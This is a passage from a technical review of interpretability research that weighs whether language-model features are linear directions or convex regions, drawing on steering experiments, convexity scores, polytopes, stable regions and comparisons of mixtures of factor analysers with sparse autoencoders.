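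In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer expressed the behaviour. The score typically rose at low strengths, peaked and then declined. A minority of behaviours, mainly style and formatting, benefited from stronger steering. Imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie did worst and deteriorated early.

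*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), a smaller-scale comparison, describes three increasing steering strengths: one at which the behaviour changes, one at which steering works best and one at which the text collapses.

### The edge of a region, or damage?

The region account predicts a decline like the one Bas and Novak found when an activation passes through a region and out the far side. Public figures fit this reading well because a person combines many properties, so the region for that person might be small and easy to overshoot.

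But strong steering also pushes activations outside their range in training, and later layers may fail to process them. A garbled answer can't express much of Marie Curie's character, even if the feature is still present in the activations. In Bas and Novak's experiment, the coherence and relevance of the answers fell steadily as the steering strength increased, even while the behaviour was still getting stronger.

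The theory also predicts that damage begins as soon as the strength moves away from zero, with no need to cross a boundary. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that for small strengths, the model's error in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of the strength α, so doubling α roughly quadruples the added error. They observed this U-shaped curve around zero in all of their models.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* reports that strong emotional steering produced Chinese words in the output of Qwen2.5 models, and that these words still matched the intended emotion. The steering therefore conveyed the emotion even when it degraded the text. The paper treats this result as preliminary because it covers only four emotions and one pair of models.

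Damage therefore seems to explain more of the evidence, although it doesn't rule out a region boundary. A better test would score the behaviour only in answers that are still coherent. If the behaviour also declined in those answers, a boundary would become the more likely explanation. Bas and Novak report separate averages for behaviour and coherence, which don't settle whether damage or a boundary caused the decline.

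Vectors built from more examples also worked best at higher strengths. However, the average difference between positive and negative examples shrank with more data. If this made the vectors shorter, they needed larger multipliers to move the activation the same distance, so the result may not be evidence against a fixed boundary.

Steering has nearly linear effects within the range where it does little damage. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares 14 directions, ranging from the difference between two averages to the direction of a probe, at a fixed level of side effects. It predicts each direction's effect from how hard one can push before reaching that level and from the direction's cosine with the difference between the averages. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00 in six cases, though the predicted effects were too low in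 two places. Probe directions steered weakly because their cosines were only 0.25 to 0.46. These results support features being directions over short distances, but an activation moving towards a region could behave the same way until it reached the far side.

### Why steering vectors are unreliable

The region account also predicts that the same vector will have different effects from different starting points. Steering does vary this way. Braun cites earlier work in which a vector helped on average but had no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs.

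Adding a poorly aimed vector could also weaken a feature, even if the feature is a direction. Suppose we rescale the activation to length one and read the feature from the first coordinate. At (1, 0) the reading is 1. Adding (0.2, 1) gives (1.2, 1), which has a length of about 1.56, so the reading falls to 0.77. The added vector points slightly towards the feature, but it increases the second coordinate so much that rescaling lowers the reading.

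Braun also built steering vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. They might move activations into the same region by different routes, or they might share one component that produces the behaviour and differ only in irrelevant ones. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but adding either one raises the first coordinate by 1.

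Braun found a link between how well a behaviour's examples were separated and how well steering worked, but Bas and Novak found none, with a correlation of −0.045 across their 50 behaviours. The studies' different methods may explain the conflict. Braun's measure of separation accounts for the spread of the activations, while Bas and Novak used the size of the average difference. Braun also used multiple-choice questions, whereas Bas and Novak scored written answers.

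### Frequent facts and middle layers

Directions don't appear equally often for all kinds of information. Merullo and colleagues, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. They call a relation linear if one matrix W and one offset b can turn the activation for any subject into the activation for its object:

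object ≈ W × subject + b

In OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, relations were much more likely to be linear if their subjects and objects appeared together often, on average, in the training data. The OLMo models could also be studied over the course of training, and in them a relation usually became linear once its average co-occurrence count passed a threshold, even early in training.

Models can also learn facts that don't fit this formula. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which models had learned both countries' capitals and companies' chief executives, but only the first relation was linear. They add that frequency might not be the cause of the difference. The result limits the LRH but doesn't support convex regions, because nobody has shown what form the less frequent relations take instead. It also concerns maps between activations rather than the claim that one feature has one direction.

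How well probes and steering work also depends on the layer. For sentiment, both work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end, and Lee and colleagues report the same pattern for political views. Probes for place and time stop improving about halfway through the model. A broad study of behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy found that layer 15 of a 28-layer model worked best. In Othello-GPT, linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% accuracy halfway through its eight layers and peaked at 99.6% two layers later. Several of the clearest nonlinear representations, by contrast, come from the last layer.

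The proofs by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues don't cover the middle layers, which makes experiments on those layers more valuable as evidence. A linear readout guarantees much of the result at the last layer. But later MLPs could detect a bounded region in the middle layers, so experiments there could have failed to find a direction that keeps working.

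## How convex are the regions that have been measured?

Researchers have measured three kinds of region in trained networks. For Tětková and colleagues, a region contains the activations that a model later assigns to one class, such as "hockey". In the polytope lens proposal, it contains the activations that switch on the same neurons. In work on "stable regions", it contains activations that lead to nearly the same output. Only Tětková and colleagues measured convexity. Polytopes are convex by construction, and researchers studying stable regions didn't measure their shape. None of these regions has to be bounded, so "region" includes unbounded ones below.

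### Two scores for convexity

Tětková and colleagues studied models trained on unlabelled data. These models don't predict classes, so the researchers froze each one and trained a linear layer on its last activations to predict a set of classes. At every layer, the region for "hockey" contains the activations of every input classified as "hockey", including those classified wrongly.

Their first score, Euclidean convexity, tests the definition of a convex set almost literally:

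1. Pick two inputs that the model classifies as hockey, and take their activations at one layer.
2. Place ten evenly spaced points on the straight segment between them.
3. Run each point through the remaining layers and record the predicted class.
4. Count the share of points that the model still classifies as hockey.

If eight of the ten points keep the prediction, the pair scores 0.8. The average over many pairs is the score for the class at that layer.

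The second score, graph convexity, accounts for the fact that activations may lie on a curved surface, in which case a straight segment between two of them would pass through empty space. Tětková and colleagues connect each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and find the shortest path along these connections between two members of a class. The score is the share of activations between the two endpoints that belong to the class. If the path between two hockey activations passes through four others and three of those are hockey, it scores 0.75. Two directly connected activations score 1, and two with no path between them score 0.

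A crescent-shaped region can have a high graph score and a low Euclidean one, because a path can follow the curve but a straight segment between the tips leaves the region. The opposite happens when a class consists of two separate clusters on the same side of a flat boundary. The segments between them never cross the boundary, but the paths may run through other classes or not exist.

Both scores are averages, so a high score doesn't mean that a region is nearly convex. Suppose a class's region consists of two separate convex pieces of equal size, and half of any segment from one piece to the other lies outside the region. About half of all random pairs of points fall within the same piece and score 1, and the rest score about 0.5, so the class scores about 0.75.

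### Results in four transformers

The table shows the four transformers in the 2023 preprint. The fifth model, for wrist-sensor data, was a convolutional network. "Frozen" is the accuracy after training only the added linear layer on the classes, and "fine-tuned" is the accuracy after further training the model itself.

| Model | Inputs | Classes | Graph score with random labels | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
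|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| data2vec | Photographs | 1,000 | 0.1% | 47% | 84% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Spoken digits | 10 | 9% | 64% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa | Newsgroup posts | 20 | 5% | 60% | 69% |
| I-JEPA | Images of blood cells | 8 | 13% | 85% | 94% |

The random labels provide a baseline for the graph score. With C classes of equal size, a randomly labelled activation has a 1 in C chance of belonging to the right class, so the baseline score should be about 1/C. The real scores were well above this in every model, but this is weak evidence of convexity, since any tendency for members of a class to lie near each other would raise the score above 1/C. The baseline also doesn't apply to the Euclidean score. A better baseline for the Euclidean score would be the same network with random weights and a trained linear layer on top.

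Fine-tuning generally raised both scores. In I-JEPA, for example, the graph score levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after. In RoBERTa before fine-tuning, the Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half of the network, while the graph score hardly changed. Even after fine-tuning, RoBERTa's graph score was below 100% at the last layer. Tětková and colleagues suggest this is because some topics are so closely related that the shortest path between two posts on one topic runs through posts on another.

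The two scores had a correlation of 0.57 across classes, which fits the idea that they measure related but different properties. They showed no particular correlation in RoBERTa before fine-tuning, perhaps because its regions were in several pieces.

Tětková and colleagues also tested whether convexity helps a model learn, as Gärdenfors' theory predicts for people. They compared each class's convexity before fine-tuning with its recall afterwards (the share of the class's members that the model recognises). The correlation was 0.22 ± 0.06 for graph convexity and 0.24 ± 0.06 for Euclidean convexity. In the preprint, they call this a strong association, but even the higher correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variance in recall. Both correlations also pool classes from all the datasets, and the scores depend on the number of classes, so differences between datasets may have raised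 or lowered the correlations.

The work has since appeared in *Nature Communications*. In the university's announcement, *Peeking inside AI brains*, Jensen (2025) states the result much more strongly, saying that the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn a specialist task. The preprint's correlations don't support a rule that firm. A follow-up by Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, found that convexity in vision transformers also correlates with how well the models match human behaviour.

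### Why directions predict high scores too

A class can have a convex region without being an internal feature of the model. Suppose "sport" and "ice" are each directions, and a model classifies a post as hockey whenever both are above some threshold. The region for hockey is then the overlap of two half-spaces, which is convex, although the model has no separate feature for hockey. For the two image models, Tětková and colleagues also averaged the activations over all the patches of an image, so these weren't the activations of single tokens.

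The Euclidean score also has to reach 100% at the last layer, because a linear classifier always has convex decision regions. The same would be true at any earlier layer if the layers after it acted linearly. A high score in the middle of a model therefore suggests that the rest of the network behaves rather like a linear classifier on the segment between two members. We would expect this if features are directions, so a low score would have been a problem for both the direction account and the convex-region account.

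Interpolation can't show whether a region is bounded, either. In the triangle with corners (1, −1), (1, 1) and (3, 0), the points (1.5, 0) and (2, 0) are both inside, and so is every point between them. We only find that the triangle ends if we continue along the line, for example to (5, 0). A line through a bounded region leaves it on both sides, but a line through a half-space leaves it on one side at most. So one could extend the segments in both directions and count how often the prediction changes at both ends.

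Even this test would be hard to interpret when classes compete. A model may stop predicting "hockey" because another class's score has risen faster, as "ecstatic" overtook "happy" in the steering example. Measuring one feature's effect on its own would be better.

### The polytope lens

In 2022, researchers at the AI company Conjecture proposed that polytopes might describe neural networks better than directions do. Each ReLU neuron in a layer switches between off (zero) and on (positive) at a flat boundary in the layer's input space. These boundaries divide the space into polytopes, and all inputs in the same polytope turn on the same neurons.

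The three neurons that detect our triangle switch on or off along three lines, which cut the plane into seven pieces. If we write 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, the triangle has the code 000. The piece to its left, containing (−1, 0), has the code 100, and the piece beyond its far corner, containing (5, 0), has the code 011. A neuron that is off outputs zero, and one that is on outputs a linear function plus an offset, so within each piece the layer computes a single linear function plus an offset. The next layer's boundaries are flat within each piece and bend only where they cross into another, so they cut the pieces into smaller ones that are also convex.

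The convexity of polytopes therefore follows from the network's arithmetic. In reply to the polytope proposal, Neel Nanda pointed out that a ReLU network with random weights has polytopes too. The polytope description is also only approximate for transformers, because attention and normalisation aren't linear over any region, and many models use smooth functions in place of ReLU.

The researchers proposed that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes, since a network has far too many polytopes for each to be a feature. Neighbours differ in the state of only one neuron, so the network usually treats activations in them similarly. But a group of convex pieces need not be convex, so under the polytope lens a feature is a region that may not be convex. Suppose a feature consists of the triangle and the pieces with codes 100 and 010. The points (0, 1) and (2, 3) both belong to it, but (0.5,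 1.5), which lies on the segment between them, has the code 110 and doesn't.

### What the polytope experiments found

The Conjecture researchers tested the idea on InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, and on GPT-2 models. They grouped nearby activations into clusters and looked at the inputs in each one. Most clusters had a single recognisable theme. The themes in GPT-2 Small included strings of DNA and particular emotional states. The results were similar when they clustered only the on-off codes instead of the activations.

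Clusters like these are weak evidence for regions. Another participant in the discussion observed that a model should be expected to place similar inputs close together anyway. A more surprising result would have been a single direction with several meanings splitting neatly into one stretch per meaning, but clustering whole activations didn't test for that. The researchers also extracted 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2 Small, and these were largely monosemantic too (each had one recognisable meaning). They took this to suggest that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes in the layer.

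They also checked whether polytope boundaries coincide with changes in meaning. For pairs of images, they counted the neurons that differed in state and divided by the distance between the images' activations. This boundary density was higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it became more robust in higher layers.

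The most direct test of whether features are directions gave the least favourable result for polytopes. If a feature is a direction, scaling up an activation should strengthen the feature without changing its meaning. But scaling up the activation for a photograph of a cougar changed the classifier's prediction to cheetah. Under the polytope lens, such changes should happen where the activation crosses many boundaries. However, the boundaries were concentrated between the origin and the original activation, and the predicted class often changed much further out, where there were few boundaries. This concentration appeared even for directions made of random noise, though not in untrained networks. The researchers concluded that polytopes seem to mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

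The change from cougar to cheetah is a problem for a simple version of the direction account, but the problem may not arise in transformers, which, unlike InceptionV1, rescale each activation before the next layer uses it. Nanda raised this rescaling as an objection to polytopes.

It is also unclear how regions would combine. A photograph of a duck on a sunny day contains both "duck" and "sunny", and with directions the model can add the two. A clustering puts the photograph in one cluster, which might be "duck on a sunny day", and gives no way to separate that into "duck" and "sunny". The Conjecture researchers said they had no solution yet and weren't sure that the benefits of polytopes were worth the extra complexity. They suggested that it might help to describe networks with both directions and polytopes.

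### Plateaus in the output

Even if single polytopes are too small to matter, a model might process large groups of them in much the same way. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, found signs of this in GPT-2. When they moved an activation, the output at first barely changed, which they called an activation plateau. They also reported that moving an activation towards another real activation affected the output more than moving it in a random direction. In a later note, Heimersheim wrote that he was less confident in this second result, because the choice of baseline might explain much of it.

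Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, followed a straight line all the way from one activation to another. They took two prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each, just after the first layer. Call these activations A and B. They then ran the first prompt again with a mixture of the two in place of A, and measured how far the output had moved:

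d(α) = length of F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))

Here F is the rest of the model, with the earlier tokens of the first prompt left in place, and α runs from 0 (pure A) to 1 (pure B). F's output is the last layer's activation, before the unembedding matrix. Dividing d(α) by d(1) gives a curve that starts at 0 and ends at 1.

In one pair, the first prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the second ended in "in" instead of "very". The model, Qwen2-0.5B, would continue the first with "quiet" and the second with "a". As α increased, the curve stayed nearly flat, jumped, and flattened again. For another pair, whose prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the activations from the first pair lie in different stable regions separated by a sharp boundary, while those from the second pair probably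 share a region.

Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The typical jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, whereas models with random weights gave almost straight lines. Stable regions therefore come from training, unlike polytopes. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. When they intervened after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a marked jump.

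To compare stable regions with polytopes, Janiak and colleagues counted the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B that changed sign between α = 0 and α = 1. A gate acts much like a ReLU neuron, so each sign change means the activation has crossed at least one polytope boundary. For a typical pair, they found hundreds or thousands of sign changes but usually only one jump in the output. The true number of crossings is probably higher, because the count covers only one layer and misses gates that switch and then switch back. Stable regions therefore seem to contain many polytopes, though they describe this evidence as indirect and didn't estimate the size of a region.

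### Meaning, or just the last word?

Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions correspond to differences in meaning. Their larger experiment supports the narrower claim that the regions correspond to differences in the last token. A curve that is a straight line has a slope of 1 throughout, while a sharp jump gives a much steeper slope at one point. The pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2 always ended in the same token, and those with a slope above 10 ended in different tokens. One of the pairs below 1.2 was "Israel, which he commanded our fathers, that they" and a passage that ended in "And they", which have little in common apart from the last word.

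This is unsurprising after only one layer, because the activation at the last token still consists largely of that token's embedding, and the earlier tokens stayed the same as α changed. The result may therefore show that the model distinguishes sharply between words, which would make the regions closer to "the word is *they*" than to abstract features such as sentiment. The pair with "mist" and "dust" suggests that meaning matters somewhat, because those prompts ended in different words and still gave a smooth curve. But Janiak and colleagues tested only three such pairs, and the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

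### Do plateaus count against directions?

*Activation plateaus*, a follow-up from October 2025, notes that plateaus raise questions about the linear representation hypothesis (LRH) and may matter for steering. If features were directions and the rest of the model responded in proportion to their strengths, the output should change steadily between A and B.

However, a model can turn a direction into a plateau with two neurons. Suppose a feature's strength x rises from 0 to 1 along the segment, and an MLP computes

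ReLU(10x − 4.5) − ReLU(10x − 5.5)

The result is 0 until x = 0.45, rises to 1 at x = 0.55, and stays at 1 for all larger x. The output would have two plateaus with a sharp jump between them, even though the feature is a direction with a threshold and its region is an unbounded half-space. Plateaus are therefore evidence against the idea that every increase in a feature's strength has a proportional effect, but not against the idea that features are directions.

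Superposition gives a reason to expect plateaus. A model that filters out the faint false readings between features, as the toy models did, will also filter out small changes in an activation. Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that this kind of error correction may cause the plateaus. A reader of their report argued that plateaus follow if the LRH holds and the model works properly, because a small random change in a high-dimensional space hardly shifts the reading along any particular direction.

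A different experiment is harder to reconcile with a simple sum of directions. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations by adding up directions from a sparse autoencoder. Under the LRH, a realistic combination of the right directions should behave like a real activation. In one test of sensitivity, how closely the artificial activations resembled real ones depended on how often the strongest direction is active, the relative strengths of the directions, and the angles between the strongest direction and the others. But the artificial activations lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. Real activations may occupy special places that a sum of features doesn't capture, as the region account would suggest. The autoencoder may also have learned the wrong directions, or the combinations may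 never occur in real text.

### Why the stable-region experiments don't test convexity

To test whether a stable region is convex, we would need to check the segment between two activations already known to be in the same region. Janiak and colleagues instead counted two activations as being in the same region if the output didn't jump along that segment, so no pair within a region could fail the test. If two activations gave nearly the same output, but the output jumped away and then back along the segment between them, that would show that a region has a dent or a gap. One could search for such pairs by first grouping activations by their outputs.

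Some of the data needed to test convexity may already exist. Janiak and colleagues drew flat slices through the residual stream of OLMo-7B, each containing three real activations, and coloured every point by how similar its output was to the outputs for those three. During training, a smooth blend of colours turned into solid patches with sharp edges, and some patches appeared to split. Any flat slice through a convex region is convex, so a patch with a clear dent would show that its region is not convex, as long as its colour stood for one output. Convex patches would be weaker evidence for convexity, because a region in thousands of dimensions can be dented in directions that the slice misses. The slices also extend only a quarter of the way beyond the three activations, too short a distance to show whether a patch eventually ends or continues indefinitely, like a half-space.

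## Which account fits better when both are fitted to one model?

We can compare the two accounts more directly by fitting a direction-based method and a region-based method to the same activations. Shafran and colleagues did this for two language models, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for directions and a mixture of factor analysers (MFA) for regions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* did it for the image transformer DINOv2. The region-based methods did better on several measures. But they also had some unrelated advantage in most of the comparisons, and the regions that did well in the language models need not be convex.

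### How a mixture of factor analysers works

An MFA covers activation space with overlapping regions, each with its own centre and a few local directions. It describes an activation x in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the centre, the columns of Wₖ are the local directions, z holds the distance to move along each of them, and ε is noise. Both z and ε follow bell curves around zero. Activations are therefore most common near the centre and thin out gradually, so a region has no sharp edge.

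For example, suppose a region for film genres has its centre at (4, 2, 0) and a single local direction, (0, 1, 1), that points towards television. The activation (4.1, 3, 1) is the centre plus one step along the local direction, with (0.1, 0, 0) left over as noise.

Since regions overlap, an activation may fit several of them. The MFA gives each region a weight, called its responsibility, which depends on how common the region is and how probable the activation would be there. These weights sum to one. The MFA reconstructs the activation as the sum of μₖ + Wₖz over all regions, weighted by responsibility, though Shafran and colleagues treat the result as essentially one centre plus one local offset.

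The researchers trained twelve MFAs on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using two layers of each model, about a third and two thirds of the way through. Each MFA had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten local directions per region, and was trained on 100 million activations. The researchers set the initial centres with K-means, a clustering algorithm, then used gradient descent to adjust the centres, local directions and noise together to make the training activations as probable as possible.

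### Regions that need not be convex

Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in various contexts, while others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. Gemma's regions tended to be narrow, especially when there were more of them. Most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 regions.

A single concept often covered several regions. "Emotions", for instance, included neighbouring regions for happiness and surprise. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to compare 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours. In this comparison, 61% of the regions shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. The other 39% shared a theme with none, so nearby regions are only sometimes related.

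An MFA's regions need not be convex. Suppose two equally common regions on a number line are both centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. If we assign each point to the more probable region, the narrow region gets everything between about −1.57 and 1.57. The wide region gets everything outside that range, so it isn't convex because it has a gap in the middle.

An MFA would also find meaningful regions if features were directions. Suppose "French" and "legal" are two perpendicular directions, each either absent or present at strength 1. Apart from noise, activations would lie at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An MFA could fit them with four regions, including one for French legal text, and an SAE could fit them with two directions. With 20 such features there are about a million combinations, so an MFA with 32,000 regions would have to merge many of them.

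The MFA's output is a sum of vectors, like an SAE's. Shafran and colleagues write it as a dictionary of every centre and local direction, multiplied by a list of coefficients. With 32,000 regions, the dictionary has 352,000 vectors. The main difference from an SAE is a gate that lets a local direction contribute only to the extent that the activation belongs to its region. An MFA can therefore beat an SAE because some directions matter only in one part of the space, whatever the shape of that part.

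### Are the parts easier to interpret?

Shafran and colleagues broke 50 activations into parts with MFAs and with SAEs, and judged whether each part made sense in its context. They calculated the interpretable parts' share of the total length of all parts. If three parts have lengths 6, 3 and 1, and only the first and last are interpretable, the score is 0.7. The MFAs scored 0.96 on average and the SAEs 0.29. By count rather than length, 75% of the active SAE features weren't interpretable from the context.

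The gap is large, but the two methods were tested differently. For each SAE feature, a language model checked whether a ready-made description from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue, was relevant to the text, so a meaningful direction with a poor description would fail. For the MFA's local offset, graduate students checked whether the activation and its ten nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that the ten furthest points lacked. This mostly tests whether nearby activations have similar meanings, and the SAE's features weren't tested this way.

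Scoring by length also favours centres. Suppose the average of all activations is (10, 0) and a region's centre is (10, 2). Nearly all of the centre's length comes from the average, which all regions share, but the whole length counts as interpretable if the region has a clear theme.

### Locating a variable

A more practical test is whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a particular piece of information, so that changing that part changes the model's answer. Shafran and colleagues ran this test on two sets of tasks from a public benchmark. RAVEL covers facts such as a city's continent, country and language, and MCQA covers the model's record of which option in a multiple-choice question is correct.

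Shafran and colleagues compared the MFA with four other methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Desiderata-Based Masking (DBM) uses labelled examples to choose which entries of a list of vectors to keep. It can be applied to the activation's own coordinates or to the output of another method, and they also used it to choose among the MFA's parts. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses labelled examples to train a linear subspace for the variable directly. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent at its best layer.

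| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
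| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat the SAE on all eight tasks and DBM on five. It beat DAS only on the two continent tasks, by 1.5 and 0.5 points, and trailed it by about 12 and 21 points on MCQA. A linear subspace can therefore do about as well as the MFA or better on every task when it is learned from labelled examples. The results give no evidence that a region captures information in these tasks that a linear subspace cannot.

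Some of the MFA's lead over SAEs on this benchmark may come from a closer match to the task. Shafran and colleagues trained new, much smaller MFAs on the benchmark's own training data, with 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported results for the best settings. The SAE scores came from the benchmark's original paper, which used public SAEs trained on general text.

Shafran and colleagues also tried removing parts of the MFA. In Gemma, the centres alone did as well on RAVEL as the full MFA, with scores of 86, 64 and 59. For example, the region containing the activation was enough to recover a city's continent. But on MCQA, the score fell from 80 to 39 without the local directions.

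In another test, Shafran and colleagues replaced the whole mixture with a single factor analysis, which has one set of directions for the entire space. It matched the MFA on RAVEL, so dividing the space into regions wasn't necessary there. On MCQA, it scored only 35.0% in Gemma and 34.8% in Llama, and they take this as evidence that locality is needed.

This last result is weaker evidence than it seems. The single factor analysis had only as many directions as one region of the MFA, 25 or 50, while the whole MFA had at least 100 regions and so at least 2,500 directions. PCA also uses one set of directions for the whole space, and it scored 77.9% and 74.3% on the same tasks. The single factor analysis may therefore have failed because it had too few directions, rather than because it used the same ones everywhere.

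### Steering towards a centre

Shafran and colleagues steered in two ways. They either moved an activation x part of the way towards a region's centre μ, giving (1 − α)x + αμ, or added a step along the region's local directions. Moving towards the centre usually brought out a broad topic, while moving along the local directions usually brought out a narrower one. In Llama, the centre of a region for superheroes promoted words such as "Superman", "Batman" and "Gotham". One of the region's local directions promoted "Superman", "Clark" and "krypton", and another promoted "Warner", "Nolan" and "films".

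The local directions often had these effects even when the activation started outside their region. We would expect this of ordinary directions, and it suggests that the gate in the MFA isn't always needed. Shafran and colleagues present these examples only as qualitative evidence, partly because the individual local directions are somewhat arbitrary. Rotating them within the subspace they span doesn't change how well the MFA fits.

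The main steering experiment used only the centres. Shafran and colleagues picked 250 centres or SAE features at random for each setting, started every text with "I think that", and generated eight continuations at each of about 15 strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the continuations matched the intended concept and how fluent they were, each from 0 to 2. The score for each centre or feature was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at its best strength. The harmonic mean is low if either rating is low.

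In Gemma, the MFA roughly doubled the SAE's median score. In Llama, the gain was only about a third on average, because the MFA did poorly at the earlier layer. The paper's introduction describes the gain as typically twofold, which fits Gemma better than Llama. Using more regions didn't consistently improve the MFA's score.

Two supervised methods did better than the MFA. One was prompting the model for the concept. The other, ReFT-r1, adds a trained direction to the activation, so the best method that changed activations was directional. But ReFT-r1 learned from labelled examples, which the MFA didn't have, so this doesn't show that directions are better in general.

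The MFA's advantage came from the concept ratings. Its continuations were somewhat less fluent, with average ratings of 0.84 to 0.90 in Gemma, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the SAE. The concepts also differed. Continuations for each MFA centre were rated against a description of its region, while those for each SAE feature were rated against a description from Neuronpedia. Text about superheroes may be easier to produce than text that matches a feature for some detail of grammar.

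Another experiment seems to test one of the region account's main predictions, that steering to a point should work better than steering along a vector. At the later Gemma layer, Shafran and colleagues tried both methods on 100 centres and 100 SAE features:

| | Add a vector | Move towards a point |
|---|---|---|
| MFA centres | 0.124 | 0.24 |
| SAE features | 0.195 | 0.177 |

The centres worked about twice as well when treated as points. Shafran and colleagues say that the SAE features got sharply worse when treated as points, but the drop was only 0.018 and individual scores varied by about 0.2, so it could be chance. The centres' best result was only about a quarter higher than the SAE features' best, whereas the median doubled in the main experiment.

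However, a centre is a poor choice of vector to add. In the earlier example, the average activation was (10, 0) and the centre was (10, 2). Adding the centre to the average gives (20, 2), which is about 5.7 degrees from the average, while the centre is 11.3 degrees from it. Normalisation removes the extra length, but no multiple of the centre can turn the activation by more than 11.3 degrees. A fairer test would have added the difference between the centre and the average, (0, 2), which moves the average exactly to the centre.

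The two accounts disagree about the effect of different starting points, but the experiment also used only one starting prompt, "I think that". When the model first processes this prompt, x is the same in every run, so moving towards a centre is the same as adding the fixed vector α(μ − x). Starting points can differ only once the model has begun to write its own continuation.

Finally, the strengths (α) ran from 0.15 to 0.80, so no activation reached the centre. Setting α = 2 would move an activation through the centre to the same distance on the other side. If the concept then faded while the text stayed coherent, that would be much better evidence for a bounded region than the comparison with SAEs.

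### Rebuilding the activations

The MFA is mostly limited to one centre and ten local directions, whereas an SAE can combine any of its features, so a close match in accuracy would be informative. Shafran and colleagues measured the average squared error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia text. The last column of the table shows the error from replacing each activation with the nearest of 32,000 K-means centres.

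| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 8,000 regions | MFA, 32,000 regions | Nearest centre only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

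In Shafran and colleagues' figures, the largest MFA had slightly lower error than the SAEs at layer 18 of Gemma, and all three MFAs had much lower error at layer 8 of Llama. This contradicts their statement that the SAEs had lower error in every setting.

The layer 8 result probably reflects a poorly fitted SAE more than an advantage of regions, because even the nearest centre had less than a quarter of the SAE's error. The MFA's steering results were also disappointing at this layer, so low error didn't lead to better control.

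At the other three layers, the largest MFA's error ranged from 3% below the SAE's to 35% above it. The MFA had 352,000 vectors in its dictionary, against about 65,000 for the Gemma SAE, but it could use only a few of them at a time. Adding local directions to the centres cut the error substantially. These results are reasonable evidence that activations form local groups and that each group varies mainly in a few directions of its own. But that could be true even if the groups were crescent-shaped, and so not convex, or if a direction continued to work far outside its group.

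### What 32,000 directions reveal in DINOv2

An MFA describes an activation with essentially one region, so its success doesn't test the Minkowski representation hypothesis (MRH), in which an activation is a sum of points from several regions. The evidence for MRH comes from DINOv2. *Into the Rabbit Hull* first applies the rival account, that features are directions, by training an SAE on the model's 768-dimensional activations. The SAE has 32,000 directions, uses about eight of them for each token, and explains over 88% of the variance.

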